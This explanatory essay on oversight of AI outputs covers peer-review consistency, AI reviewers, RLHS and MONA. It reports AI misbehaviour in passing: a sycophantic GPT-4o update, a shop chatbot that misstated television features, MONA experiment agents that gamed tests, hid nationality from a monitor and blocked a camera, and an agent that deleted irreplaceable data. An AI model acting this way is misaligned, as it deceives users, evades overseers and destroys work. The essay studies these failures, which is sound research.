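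GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points when the researchers told it to check its layout, correctness and verbosity. The other models the researchers analysed lost most often because they had not followed instructions. An expert's preference for a whole product can therefore depend on faults that an ordinary critic could point out.

One of the products is a professional's, which gives the comparison a fixed reference point, so a high win rate means more than beating weak alternatives. But every task comes with a precise request, so somebody has already decided what is worth doing. If the hospital requested a bed-alarm study, graders could pick the best version of AA, but nobody would ask whether the hospital should have requested BB instead.

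### The same papers before two committees

Reviewers of scientific papers have to judge whether the work was worth doing. NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, has twice tested how consistently they do this by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, revisited it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues reported the larger 2021 experiment in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

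| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| The same figure if decisions were random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

The third row comes from the acceptance rate. If each committee accepted papers at random at the 2021 rate of 22.7 percent, they would disagree on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1 percent of them. The committees did better than that, but about half of the accepted papers would still have changed with a new committee. (The 2021 figures count 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews as agreements.)

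Some of the disagreement was harmless. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the people who had overseen the disputed papers why the committees disagreed, and 48 percent of the answers were that the paper was borderline. In other cases, the committees disagreed about the value of the contribution, or one found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other missed.

The two committees agreed even less about which papers were best. In 2021, one committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers for talks and the other chose 25. Only 3 papers were on both lists, compared with about one expected from random selection. The choice also depended on factors such as interest to a broad audience, so it wasn't purely a judgement of merit.

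Cortes and Lawrence estimated where the disagreement came from by splitting each reviewer's score into three parts:

score = quality that reviewers agree on + the reviewer's general harshness or generosity + the reviewer's own opinion of this paper.

The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Leaving aside harshness, the second part, about half of the variation in scores was personal opinion. A reviewer who compares two papers is equally harsh on both, so pairwise comparison removes the variation due to harshness. It doesn't remove the much larger variation due to personal opinion, so it probably would not have made the committees agree much more often.

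Knowing the papers better might not have helped much either. Beygelzimer and colleagues describe a survey of NeurIPS authors in which co-authors disagreed, about a third of the time, over which of their joint papers was better.

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence checked whether reviewers' scores had predicted citations. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They concluded that the reviewers were better at identifying weak papers than strong ones.

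The citation data give only limited support for that conclusion, though it is plausible. Accepted papers mostly have high scores, and a narrow range of scores lowers a correlation even when the reviewers' judgement is good. Citations also measure attention more than value. Reviewers did slightly better when asked directly whether a paper might have a major impact (0.16). Their confidence in their own reviews was the best predictor (0.25), perhaps because clearly written papers are easier to review and more likely to be cited.

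### AI reviewers' criticisms

AI reviewers may be good at finding individual faults in a paper and still be poor judges of its worth. The largest study of their fault-finding is *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026). Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence, without relying on any overall verdict.

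Of GPT-5.2's criticisms, 60.0 percent met all three standards, compared with 48.2 percent for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. GPT-5.2 made more incorrect criticisms than that reviewer, but its correct ones were more often significant and well supported. The comparison somewhat favours the AI reviewers, because their instructions limited them to five criticisms and required supporting quotations. The human reviews averaged almost nine criticisms and weren't written for this test.

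An AI reviewer found 27.1 percent of the points that a given human reviewer had raised, close to the 25.8 percent that another human found. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms resembled nothing in the human reviews. On a separate measure, the overlap was 21 percent between AI reviewers and 3 percent between people, so a second AI reviewer adds less than a second person. The scientists also found that the AI reviewers lacked knowledge of particular subfields and overstated minor issues.

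Results were less favourable in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), where AI reviewers missed verified errors, gave inflated scores and described figures that nobody had shown them. In one case in *PRISM* (2026), four human reviewers together found 14 valid flaws in a paper and an AI reviewer also found 14, with almost no overlap. Half of the human criticisms concerned the design of the experiments, while the AI reviewer commented more on where the method would apply. A supervisor who wants to find as many faults as possible should probably use both human and AI reviewers.

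### AI reviewers' verdicts

Kim and colleagues chose only papers that these journals had published, so their study can't show whether an AI reviewer recognises work that isn't worth publishing. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, tested this on 300 papers submitted to ICLR, another machine-learning conference. They took equal numbers of rejected papers, papers accepted as posters and papers accepted for talks (orals), and matched them by topic. These were the median ratings:

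| Reviewer | Rejected | Poster | Oral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but none reliably distinguished posters from oral presentations. *Large language models for post-publication research evaluation* (2026) reports the same pattern. Models could identify articles that experts had recommended but struggled to distinguish finer levels of quality.

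The human ratings had an advantage at ICLR because they helped decide which papers became orals and were averaged over several reviewers, while each model reviewed a paper once. The two NeurIPS committees agreed little about which papers deserved talks, so a new group of human reviewers might not have reproduced the ICLR list either. The models may therefore be no worse than a new human reviewer at recognising the best papers, but a supervisor still could not use the models' ratings to choose between two good ones.

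An AI judge may also prefer work that resembles its own. *LLM-REVal* (2025) examined 15 pairs of papers, one by a person and one by a model, in which AI reviewers had scored the model's paper much higher. People preferred the human paper in 56.7 percent of cases and the model's in 33.3 percent. The sample is small and deliberately contains the most extreme cases. But the bias would matter in assisted evaluation, where the policy and its judge may be closely related models.

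In *Just Ask the Model*, Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026) looked at both faults and overall merit. They used evaluations from The Unjournal, which pays experts to review working papers in economics and social science and publishes the results. GPT-5 Pro rated 45 of these papers on the same scales as the experts. The researchers measured how similarly the evaluators ranked the papers, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

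GPT-5 Pro's ratings had a correlation of 0.52 with the average expert rating. After an adjustment for averages being less noisy than single ratings, the correlation was 0.44, close to the 0.43 between two individual experts. GPT-5 Pro therefore seems about as useful as one more expert for ranking papers, although these figures are uncertain because there were so few papers. It also gave higher ratings than the experts and tended to avoid very high and very low ones.

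The experts' agreement with each other depended on what they were rating:

| Criterion | Correlation between two experts |
|---|---|
| Claims and evidence | 0.40 |
| Methods | 0.36 |
| Advancing knowledge | 0.18 |
| Relevance to global priorities | 0.13 |

The evaluators agreed more about whether the research was sound than about whether it mattered. The differences in agreement could partly be chance, but they fit the NeurIPS results. Graders of clinical notes also disagreed about which missing facts were critical.

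To compare individual faults, the researchers had a newer model, GPT-5.2 Pro, list the main problems in 14 papers and then judge how well its lists matched the experts' main concerns. It found nearly all of these concerns in some papers but missed important ones in others. Klotzbücher and colleagues caution in an online supplement, *Results*, that human checks of these matches were still under way. They add that a problem missing from the experts' list may still be real, since the list contained only the concerns that The Unjournal's managers had prioritised. The ratings and the lists of problems came from different models, so the study doesn't show whether a model that ranks papers well also finds the right faults.

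### Proofs without a verdict on importance

Correctness is easier to separate from value in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which it says solve at least 372 open problems. Some of the proofs are machine-checked in Lean. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports such proofs for 127 problems. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics* reports 300 formalised results, possibly because it counts individual results instead of problems.

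The correctness of these Lean proofs is nearly settled. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, but no human has to judge the argument itself. The three manuscripts that had been withdrawn by the time *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) appeared all came from the group without Lean proofs.

Lean accepts a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 just as it accepts a proof of a famous conjecture, so mathematicians still have to judge which results are important. Their early reactions differ widely. One manuscript claims to prove a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, who wrote that for a human this would be "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked". In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's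 latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), another mathematician says he tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems, found it unintelligible, and would have thrown it away if he had received it as a journal editor.

A month earlier, after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, twenty-eight winners of the Fields Medal had raised a more general objection. They warned in an open letter that AI companies were treating open problems as benchmarks, and that this could end lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. On this view, a proof that introduces a method others can use can be worth much more than an equally correct proof of the same theorem that only settles the answer.

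Kontorovich and the letter-writers may not disagree about much. He was reacting to what the theorem states, while they were concerned with what mathematicians learn from how a model reaches it. Anyone comparing two proofs would first have to decide how much each of these matters, and more agreement among reviewers would not answer that question.

These are first impressions collected by journalists and commentators, not a systematic assessment. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and itself chose which results were significant enough to publish. The advisory group of mathematicians it consulted has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

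Kontorovich could react within hours because mathematicians have regarded the Riemann hypothesis as important for more than a century. New questions posed by a research programme have no such reputation, so evaluators would have to judge their importance as well as the answers.

### Better judgement or deference

If experts find it this hard to rank good work, an AI assistant might help, but people may follow its recommendation without judging any better themselves. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) looked for this in data from an experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022). In that experiment, people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions better than either people or the model alone.

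On a test of factual knowledge, people who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model than people who answered incorrectly, and those who exchanged none did best. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. If a person knows 40 of 100 answers and the model gets 70 percent right, both overall and on the questions the person can't answer, together they would score 40 + 0.7 × 60 = 82. That is better than either alone, even though the person never caught a mistake by evaluating the model's reasoning. If the questions are so hard that the person knows none of the answers, the pair scores the same as the model alone.

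The explanation is probably incomplete. Easy questions also need less discussion, which could produce the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues found no relationship between the number of messages and accuracy on a second test, which was about long stories that participants had no time to read.

They then ran their own experiment with 106 people and 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and Lojban. Participants saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half also received questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. Participants who received these questions were right 73 percent of the time, and the others 74 percent. Accepting every answer from GPT-4 would have given 75 percent.

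Participants in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped somewhat. But several said they had found nothing to contradict the model and took this as confirmation. This is risky when an omission is hard to find, because a person who searches in the wrong place will also find nothing.

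GPT-4 is now an old model, and experts judged that only 39 percent of the research questions it wrote about the wrong answers were likely to help. Better assistance might have improved the participants' judgement, and the authors stress that they tested only simple methods. The test questions also had right answers, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about whether people can tell which of two sound outputs is worth more. Saunders and colleagues ran a more direct test in which people chose between two summaries, and a model's critiques brought no clear benefit.

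Deference to an AI would be harder to detect in judgements of worth, because there is no answer key. If both NeurIPS committees had consulted the same AI reviewer and followed its advice, they would have agreed far more often. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would also agree if both chose papers by their number of references.

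## Can evaluators judge consequences that come long after the output?

Experts who compare hospital plans can only compare forecasts of what each plan will do for patients over the next few years, even if they all prefer the same plan. An output's foresight value is what the evaluator expects, at the time of judgement, that it will be worth, and its hindsight value is what it turns out to be worth. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses these terms to explain how training can go wrong when the two values differ.

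Suppose that bed alarms would prevent 40 injuries over two years if the nurses keep up their night rounds, but cause 20 extra injuries if they stop. Bathroom rails would prevent 20 injuries either way. An evaluator who sees a 90 percent chance that the rounds continue expects the alarms to prevent

0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 20 = 34 injuries,

and so approves them over the rails. Then the nurses stop their rounds, and the hospital has 20 more injuries instead of 20 fewer.

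This could be bad luck, because something with a 90 percent chance still fails to happen one time in ten. But if the real chance was 50 percent, the alarms would prevent only 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 20 = 10 injuries on average, and the evaluator should have chosen the rails. A developer can't tell bad luck from a bad forecast by looking at one outcome, and needs many judgements and their outcomes to find out whether evaluators have good foresight.

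Reading the plan more closely may not help, because the missing fact is how the nurses will behave. The evaluator would learn more from hospitals that already have the alarms, or from a trial on one ward. A critic could still help by asking what the nurses will do once they trust the alarms. But the plan's wording may mislead the evaluator. A confident paragraph about continued vigilance might raise the evaluator's estimate from 50 to 90 percent without changing what any nurse will do.

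### Forecasts that nobody can check in time

Paul Christiano's *Inaccessible Information* (2020) explains why training may not solve this problem. Developers know how to train models on information accessible to them, but they also want models to use inaccessible information. According to the summary in the Alignment Newsletter, information is accessible if people can check it directly, or if a model trained on other accessible information would also provide it correctly. For example, a model that learns to predict what happens in a day might also predict what happens in a month.

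*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* describes an imaginary world that has machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. People there train a model on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it accurately predicts positions many days ahead. They can check each prediction by looking at the sky, but they have no such check on any explanation they might get from the model of why the planets move.

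Long-range consequences raise a similar difficulty. The hospital could train a model to predict next week's falls and correct it every week, but it would have to wait two years to check a two-year forecast. Two models might predict next week's falls equally well, but over longer periods one might give its best forecast while the other gives whatever the evaluators will find convincing. Both would get the same score on every weekly test, so the tests would give the developer no reason to prefer the honest one.

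This doesn't show that training would produce the second model. An honest model could fail too, if the nurses give up their rounds so gradually that a week's data contain no sign of it. Developers can also check some long-range consequences by using old projects whose results they already know. That should work best for plans that resemble earlier ones. It is less reassuring for a new research programme, and least reassuring for a strategy that no person would have thought of.

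### Research ideas before and after the experiments

*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), a study of research on language models, is the closest test of whether experts can judge a plan in advance. It started with detailed proposals that expert reviewers had rated in an earlier study, some written by human researchers and the others by an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The team then recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each a proposal on a topic they had chosen.

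The researchers had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper, and spent an average of 103 hours on it. They could change experimental details, such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. A new group of 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from. These are the average scores out of 10:

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
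|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before the experiments and lower on all four afterwards. Their scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on each measure. It is less certain that the AI ideas ended up worse, because the final difference was not statistically significant when Si and colleagues counted each project once.

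The earlier scores also did little to predict which individual ideas would do well. For effectiveness, the correlation between earlier and later scores was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ones. For excitement, it was −0.32 and 0.21. With only 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones, none of these correlations is clearly different from zero. Reviewers also disagree a lot, as the NeurIPS experiments showed, which lowers correlations even when reviewers have some foresight. The evidence that reviewers overrated the AI ideas as a group is stronger.

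Poor execution doesn't seem to explain the fall. The researchers spent fewer hours on the AI ideas (an average of 94, against 113 for human ideas), but reviewers rated both groups of projects about equally for code quality and faithfulness to the original proposal. In six AI projects, researchers replaced a proposed study of human judgements with automatic scoring to save time and money. One of these proposals had impressed a reviewer because it promised to recruit native speakers of several languages. Excluding these six projects did not change the result.

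The reviewers' comments suggest a simpler explanation. Before the experiments, many reviewers assumed the method would work. One wrote "This is pretty hard to predict" and said the paper would be good if the experiments succeeded. Afterwards, almost all reviewers considered the results. One complained that a method did little better than asking the model to be empathetic.

Some faults were already visible in the proposals. One AI proposal relied on a dataset that didn't exist, and a critic could have discovered this by searching for it. Reviewers raised missing comparisons with existing methods much more often after the experiments than before, but checking the proposals for these comparisons might have caught the omissions in advance. Other faults are harder to predict. Somebody usually has to run the experiment to learn that a well-designed method barely improves on a simple one. The study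 doesn't separate faults that were visible in the proposals from those that took an experiment to find, so we can't tell how much of the gap a good critic would have closed.

The ideas all proposed new ways to prompt language models, and the AI that wrote half of them is now old. The reviewers had no AI assistance, and the ideas were well within human ability. Three months is also a short time. Even the final excitement score is partly a forecast, because reviewers had to judge whether the work would change the field.

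Si and colleagues suggest training models on the results of past research to predict how well an idea will work. Reviewers could use such a model to spot methods that usually disappoint, but it would have less relevant data for truly new ideas.

### One wrong step in a long run

An early decision can also have consequences later in the same piece of work. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in which AI agents fixed software, operated computers or analysed biological data. Human annotators marked the first mistake, if any, in each run. They judged every step by what the agent knew at the time, so a reasonable decision that turned out badly did not count as a mistake.

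Errors of reasoning or planning were the commonest starting point, in 46 percent of the runs that went wrong. In 69.5 percent of the runs with a mistake, the agent did not go on to solve the task, and in 38.5 percent it never noticed the mistake. The next step was much more likely to be wrong if the last one was:

| | Next step wrong after a correct step | Next step wrong after a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
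| Software engineering | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Computer use | 5.3% | 58.1% |

The researchers calculated that a step is about 14 times more likely to be wrong in software engineering, and 11 times in computer use, if the previous step was wrong. One error causing another may not explain all of this increase. Suppose nine runs in ten had no errors, and the tenth was so difficult that the agent got 40 percent of its steps wrong at random. The next step would then be wrong 40 percent of the time after a wrong step, but only 2.5 percent of the time after a correct one, even though no error had caused another.

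There is separate evidence that errors lead to later ones. AI judges classified each error as new or as the result of an earlier one. The share of new errors fell from 58 percent in the first third of a run to 39 percent in the last third. The judges did not always agree, so these percentages are approximate.

The table also shows why a critic that sees one step at a time can miss failures. After a wrong step in software engineering, the next step is correct about 60 percent of the time. The agent may be working sensibly from a false belief, so each new step looks fine on its own. In 84.1 percent of failed runs in software engineering and computer use, the last step looked correct. To see the problem, a critic would need the earlier steps and the original goal, which the strategy-level critic in MatHarness had.

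Even evaluators that see the whole run often fail to find where it first went wrong. Rahman and colleagues gave complete runs to six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and asked for the first mistake. The best model found the exact step in 26.8 percent of failed software runs, and the best in computer use found it in 32.3 percent. The best models came within three steps about half of the time. About 43 percent of the failed runs had no single turning point because the failure built up gradually.

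Models can learn to judge later consequences better. Scout, a small model, was trained on runs with a label for every step. When Scout chose among several attempts at each task on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer use, the success rate was 90.2 percent, compared with 81.8 percent for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6. Having several attempts to choose from is itself an advantage, but larger models choosing from the same attempts did worse than Scout.

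Some of the harm lay outside the task, where a final test would not detect it. One agent ran out of disk space, deleted the largest directory it could find, then finished its task and passed. The directory had held the only copy of a long-running experiment, so weeks of computation were lost. A critic that checked only whether the deletion freed enough space would have approved it. An audit found 65 unsafe actions of various kinds, three quarters of them irreversible.

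*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, observes that a single pass or fail becomes less informative as tasks get longer, and that researchers increasingly score individual steps instead. It warns that the scores used to train agents and those used to evaluate them may share assumptions about what counts as progress. If both treat freeing disk space as progress, neither score will show that the experiment was lost.

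### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because the new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to reverse the update three days after releasing it.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model did well on most of the company's tests, and that the small group of users who tried it before the full release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests that decided the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to trust the positive results, and later called this the wrong decision.

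The testers could tell that something was wrong with the update as a whole but did not name the fault. Similarly, the models in Saunders and colleagues' experiment gave scores that reflected more than their written criticisms did. A supervisor who acts only on specific, confirmed flaws would also have released the update.

Short-term feedback seems to have helped cause the sycophancy and been one reason OpenAI missed it. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes this helped weaken the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first statement on the episode, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. If an answer supports a user's bad decision, the user may rate it highly and regret the decision a month later.

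The update combined several changes, so we can't tell from OpenAI's account how much damage the ratings did by themselves. The problem was also unusually easy to notice once millions of people had the model. If the flattery had been milder and its effects had taken a year to appear, three days of complaints would not have revealed them.

### Showing evaluators a simulated outcome

Liang and colleagues propose letting evaluators see an output's consequences before they rate it. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a model simulates those consequences so that real people don't have to live with the results of bad advice.

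They measure an outcome by its utility to the user, added up over time:

utility = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the immediate benefit, r₁ is the benefit one period later, and so on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later benefits count for less. An evaluator at the end of a conversation has to estimate this sum, and there are two sets of beliefs they could base it on:

foresight value = expected utility, given what the person believes after the conversation

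hindsight value = expected utility, given what a separate simulator believes about the world

Hindsight value in this sense is still an estimate. Its advantage is that what the AI says can change the person's beliefs but not the factual information the simulator uses, as long as that information doesn't come from the conversation. Misleading advice still affects what the person decides to do, so the simulation can show the consequences.

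The main experiment was an online shop:

1. A simulated customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Three televisions are on offer, and only the chatbot can see their features.
2. The customer asks the chatbot about them and then buys one or none.
3. The simulator reveals whether the purchase meets the requirement.
4. The customer compares two such visits and chooses the better one, and the developer trains the chatbot on these choices.

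Ordinary training skips the third step. To see which method helped customers more, the researchers gave each purchase a true utility. Buying nothing scored 0, and a product that failed the requirement scored −1. Otherwise the score was the lowest price that would have met the requirement, divided by the price paid. These are the results for one chatbot, Llama-2-7B, on scales from −1 to 1:

| Feedback used in training | Customer's rating | True utility |
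|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by a larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The chatbot trained on immediate ratings learned to please customers while selling them the wrong product. In one example, it said that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The version trained with hindsight said that none of the three had it. Customers were better off with this version, although its ratings were lower.

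The researchers then tested a different pair of chatbots on 200 real people, who at first could not tell which gave better advice. Right after deciding, people rated the chatbot trained on immediate feedback 3.74 out of 5 and the one trained with hindsight 3.69. Once buyers had learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the product, was 64 percent for the first chatbot and 23 percent for the second.

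This is strong evidence that feedback can come too early, but outcomes in the shop are easy to simulate. The simulator only has to look up whether a television has 8K resolution. That may be why the smaller simulator did nearly as well as the larger one. For the hospital plan, the simulator would have to predict what the nurses will do.

Liang and colleagues argue that a simulator's mistakes are less dangerous than a person's because the AI has no incentive to distort the simulation. This is right about persuasion, but training can still favour plans that do better in simulation than they would in reality. If simulated nurses always respond to alarms, plans that rely on alarms will do well every time, and evaluators who have seen these outcomes may be even more confident in the plans.

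The simulation also has to run for long enough. If it covers N periods after the decision, the researchers prove that the error in comparing two outputs is at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × the largest possible difference in total utility.

This limit shrinks as N grows, but slowly if the distant future matters. Suppose each period is a week and γ is 0.99. After half a year of simulation, the limit is still 76 percent of the largest possible difference, and after two years it is 35 percent. These are worst cases, and most plans would fall far below them. But the hospital should worry about plans with good early results and bad late ones. The researchers acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for long processes with many stages.

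### Rewarding the forecast instead of the outcome

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) take nearly the opposite approach. They worry that an agent rewarded for later outcomes will learn to influence how people measure those outcomes. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, therefore makes the agent short-sighted and leaves the planning to an overseer.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action with the highest value of

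reward now + expected later rewards,

usually with a discount on the later ones. Under MONA, it learns to maximise

reward now + the overseer's approval.

The approval is a forecast of how much the action will help later. The overseer can take as much time as they like to make it, and can even use prediction markets or whole research projects. But the forecast must not depend on what happened after the agent acted.

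Suppose an agent first designs the hospital's form for reporting falls and then chooses a way to prevent them, with a higher reward if staff report fewer falls. Suppose also that the overseer gives a clear form 8 points and a tedious one 6, but that the tedious form earns 10 points later, compared with 5 for the clear form, because it discourages reporting. Ordinary training favours the tedious form, by 16 points to 13, while MONA favours the clear form, by 8 to 6. This holds even if the overseer never realises that a tedious form could hide falls, as long as they prefer the clear one.

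The researchers tested this in three settings. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and received a reward if the program passed those tests. A judge checked that the tests were correct but not that they were thorough. (The researchers had told the model that it was a bad programmer, to leave room for training to improve it.) The ordinary agent learned to write correct but easy tests, then poor code that passed them. The MONA agent got less reward in training, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

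In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The right answer in the artificial data always matched nationality, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. The ordinary agent learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary. It described the same finances more sceptically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor didn't detect this. The MONA agent was right about as often as is possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

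The third setting was a simple grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. The task ended when a camera detected a box going in. An agent that planned far ahead learned to block the camera with one box so that it could push both into the hole, but the MONA agent did not.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested approval based on a simulated result. In the loan setting, they had a fixed copy of a model make a decision from each summary, and used the reward for that decision as the approval. The agent again learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summaries. The researchers see this as a warning about hindsight methods such as RLHS, which they think address flattery but may encourage multi-step schemes.

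The warning depends on how well the outcome is measured. In the loan experiment, the reward for the decision itself favoured discrimination, so a method that used it was bound to bring the discrimination back. In the shop, the outcome was what the customer wanted to know. Evaluators have good reason to use the real outcome when they can measure it, and to avoid any measure the agent can manipulate. Anyone who trains an agent on an incomplete measure of success has this problem to some degree.

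MONA doesn't fix the overseer's weaknesses. The agent no longer benefits from arranging future rewards, but it can still benefit from making an action sound better than it is, as the shop's chatbot did under immediate feedback. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't prevent this and suggest combining it with scalable oversight, so somebody still has to judge the long-range worth of each step.

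Only the grid experiment tested poor foresight. The overseer's approval was based on how useful each move was to an agent that did the task properly, with random errors added. When the errors were large, the agent had to plan some way ahead to succeed, but there was still a range of planning horizons in which it did the task and left the camera alone. People's errors, however, are often not random. If every overseer wrongly believes that nurses will keep up their rounds, asking more overseers won't correct the forecast.

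One drawback is that an agent trained with MONA won't learn a good plan that its overseer can't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts at first but turned out to be brilliant. They expect MONA to be unnecessary for current systems. They intend it for much more capable ones, whose plans people may be unable to check, but none of their experiments involved such a system.

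RLHS would wrongly reward the hospital's alarm plan if the simulator didn't predict the end of the night rounds, and MONA would do the same if the overseer didn't predict it. Under MONA, a later rise in falls would not correct the agent, because the method is designed to exclude later outcomes from the reward. The overseer could learn from the failure and be more sceptical of the next alarm plan, but then outcomes would be influencing the reward again, though more slowly.

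## Do decomposition and debate recover a judgement of the whole?

Under MONA, the overseer still needs help to judge each step. The best-known methods of scalable oversight replace one hard judgement with easier ones. In decomposition, people divide a task into smaller tasks, judge each one and combine the results. In debate, two AI systems argue about an answer until they reach a point that a person can judge unaided. In principle, people could use either method to reach a verdict on a whole plan without judging it directly.

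### Summarising a book in pieces

Labellers at OpenAI took more than 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarise it, so direct feedback on whole-book summaries is expensive. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise books while labellers worked only on short pieces of text:

1. A program cuts the book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens each.
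2. The model summarises each passage, with its summaries of earlier passages as context.
3. The program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries together, and the model summarises the result.
4. The process repeats until one summary is left, usually after three rounds of combining.
5. For training, labellers write a summary for one of these steps or choose the better of two.

Reading and summarising a whole book took a labeller over 50 times as long as one of these steps.

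For the final test, two labellers read each of 40 popular books published in 2020, after the model's training data ended, and rated the model's summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5 percent of the best model's summaries received a 6 and more than 15 percent received a 5, but their average rating was well below that of human-written summaries. The two readers of a book agreed nearly 80 percent of the time on the relative quality of the model's summaries, so people who had read the whole book could judge them fairly consistently.

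The whole-book summaries also scored significantly lower than the summaries at any single step. Wu and colleagues expected this, because errors at each level carry over into the next. They report that the summaries often read more like a list of events than a coherent account. Labellers complained that many lacked the "essence" of the story. One summary of *A Promised Land*, Barack Obama's memoir, never mentioned his presidency. The novel *In an Instant* is about Finn, a ghost who watches over the survivors of the crash that killed her, and one model summary leaves her out completely. (Labellers gave it 2 out of 7.)

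The method made such omissions hard to catch during training. Labellers compared each summary only with the text it summarised, which above the lowest level was a set of other summaries. A labeller therefore could not tell if the model had dropped an important clue at the level below. Wu and colleagues would have liked labellers to consult the book when necessary, but the models could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, and consulting the book would have made the labellers' task harder.

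Consulting the book would not have solved every problem. Wu and colleagues describe small details that gradually suggest love or resentment between two characters. Each is too minor for a chapter summary, but together they form a major theme. The hospital could lose its most important finding in the same way. Suppose 200 incident reports each mention in passing that the patient was in the bathroom. A good summary of any one report might cover the injury and treatment but leave this out. If they all did, the final summary built from them would not mention bathrooms, even though each one was fair to its report.

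The researchers also tried adding a question to every step so that the model would keep information relevant to it. In a sample of 100 questions about books and films, they judged that 29 could be answered correctly from the resulting summaries, compared with 10 from ordinary ones. At every step, the hospital could similarly ask where the patient fell, but somebody would have to think of that question first. The model also had to go through the whole text again for each new question.

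A model trained on the full process did about as well as one trained only on the first part of each book, and a later version trained on more of the full process did worse. The researchers don't know why more training at the top level, which could in theory have made the summaries more coherent, didn't help. One possible reason is that the labels were noisier at higher levels, since labellers agreed less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent.

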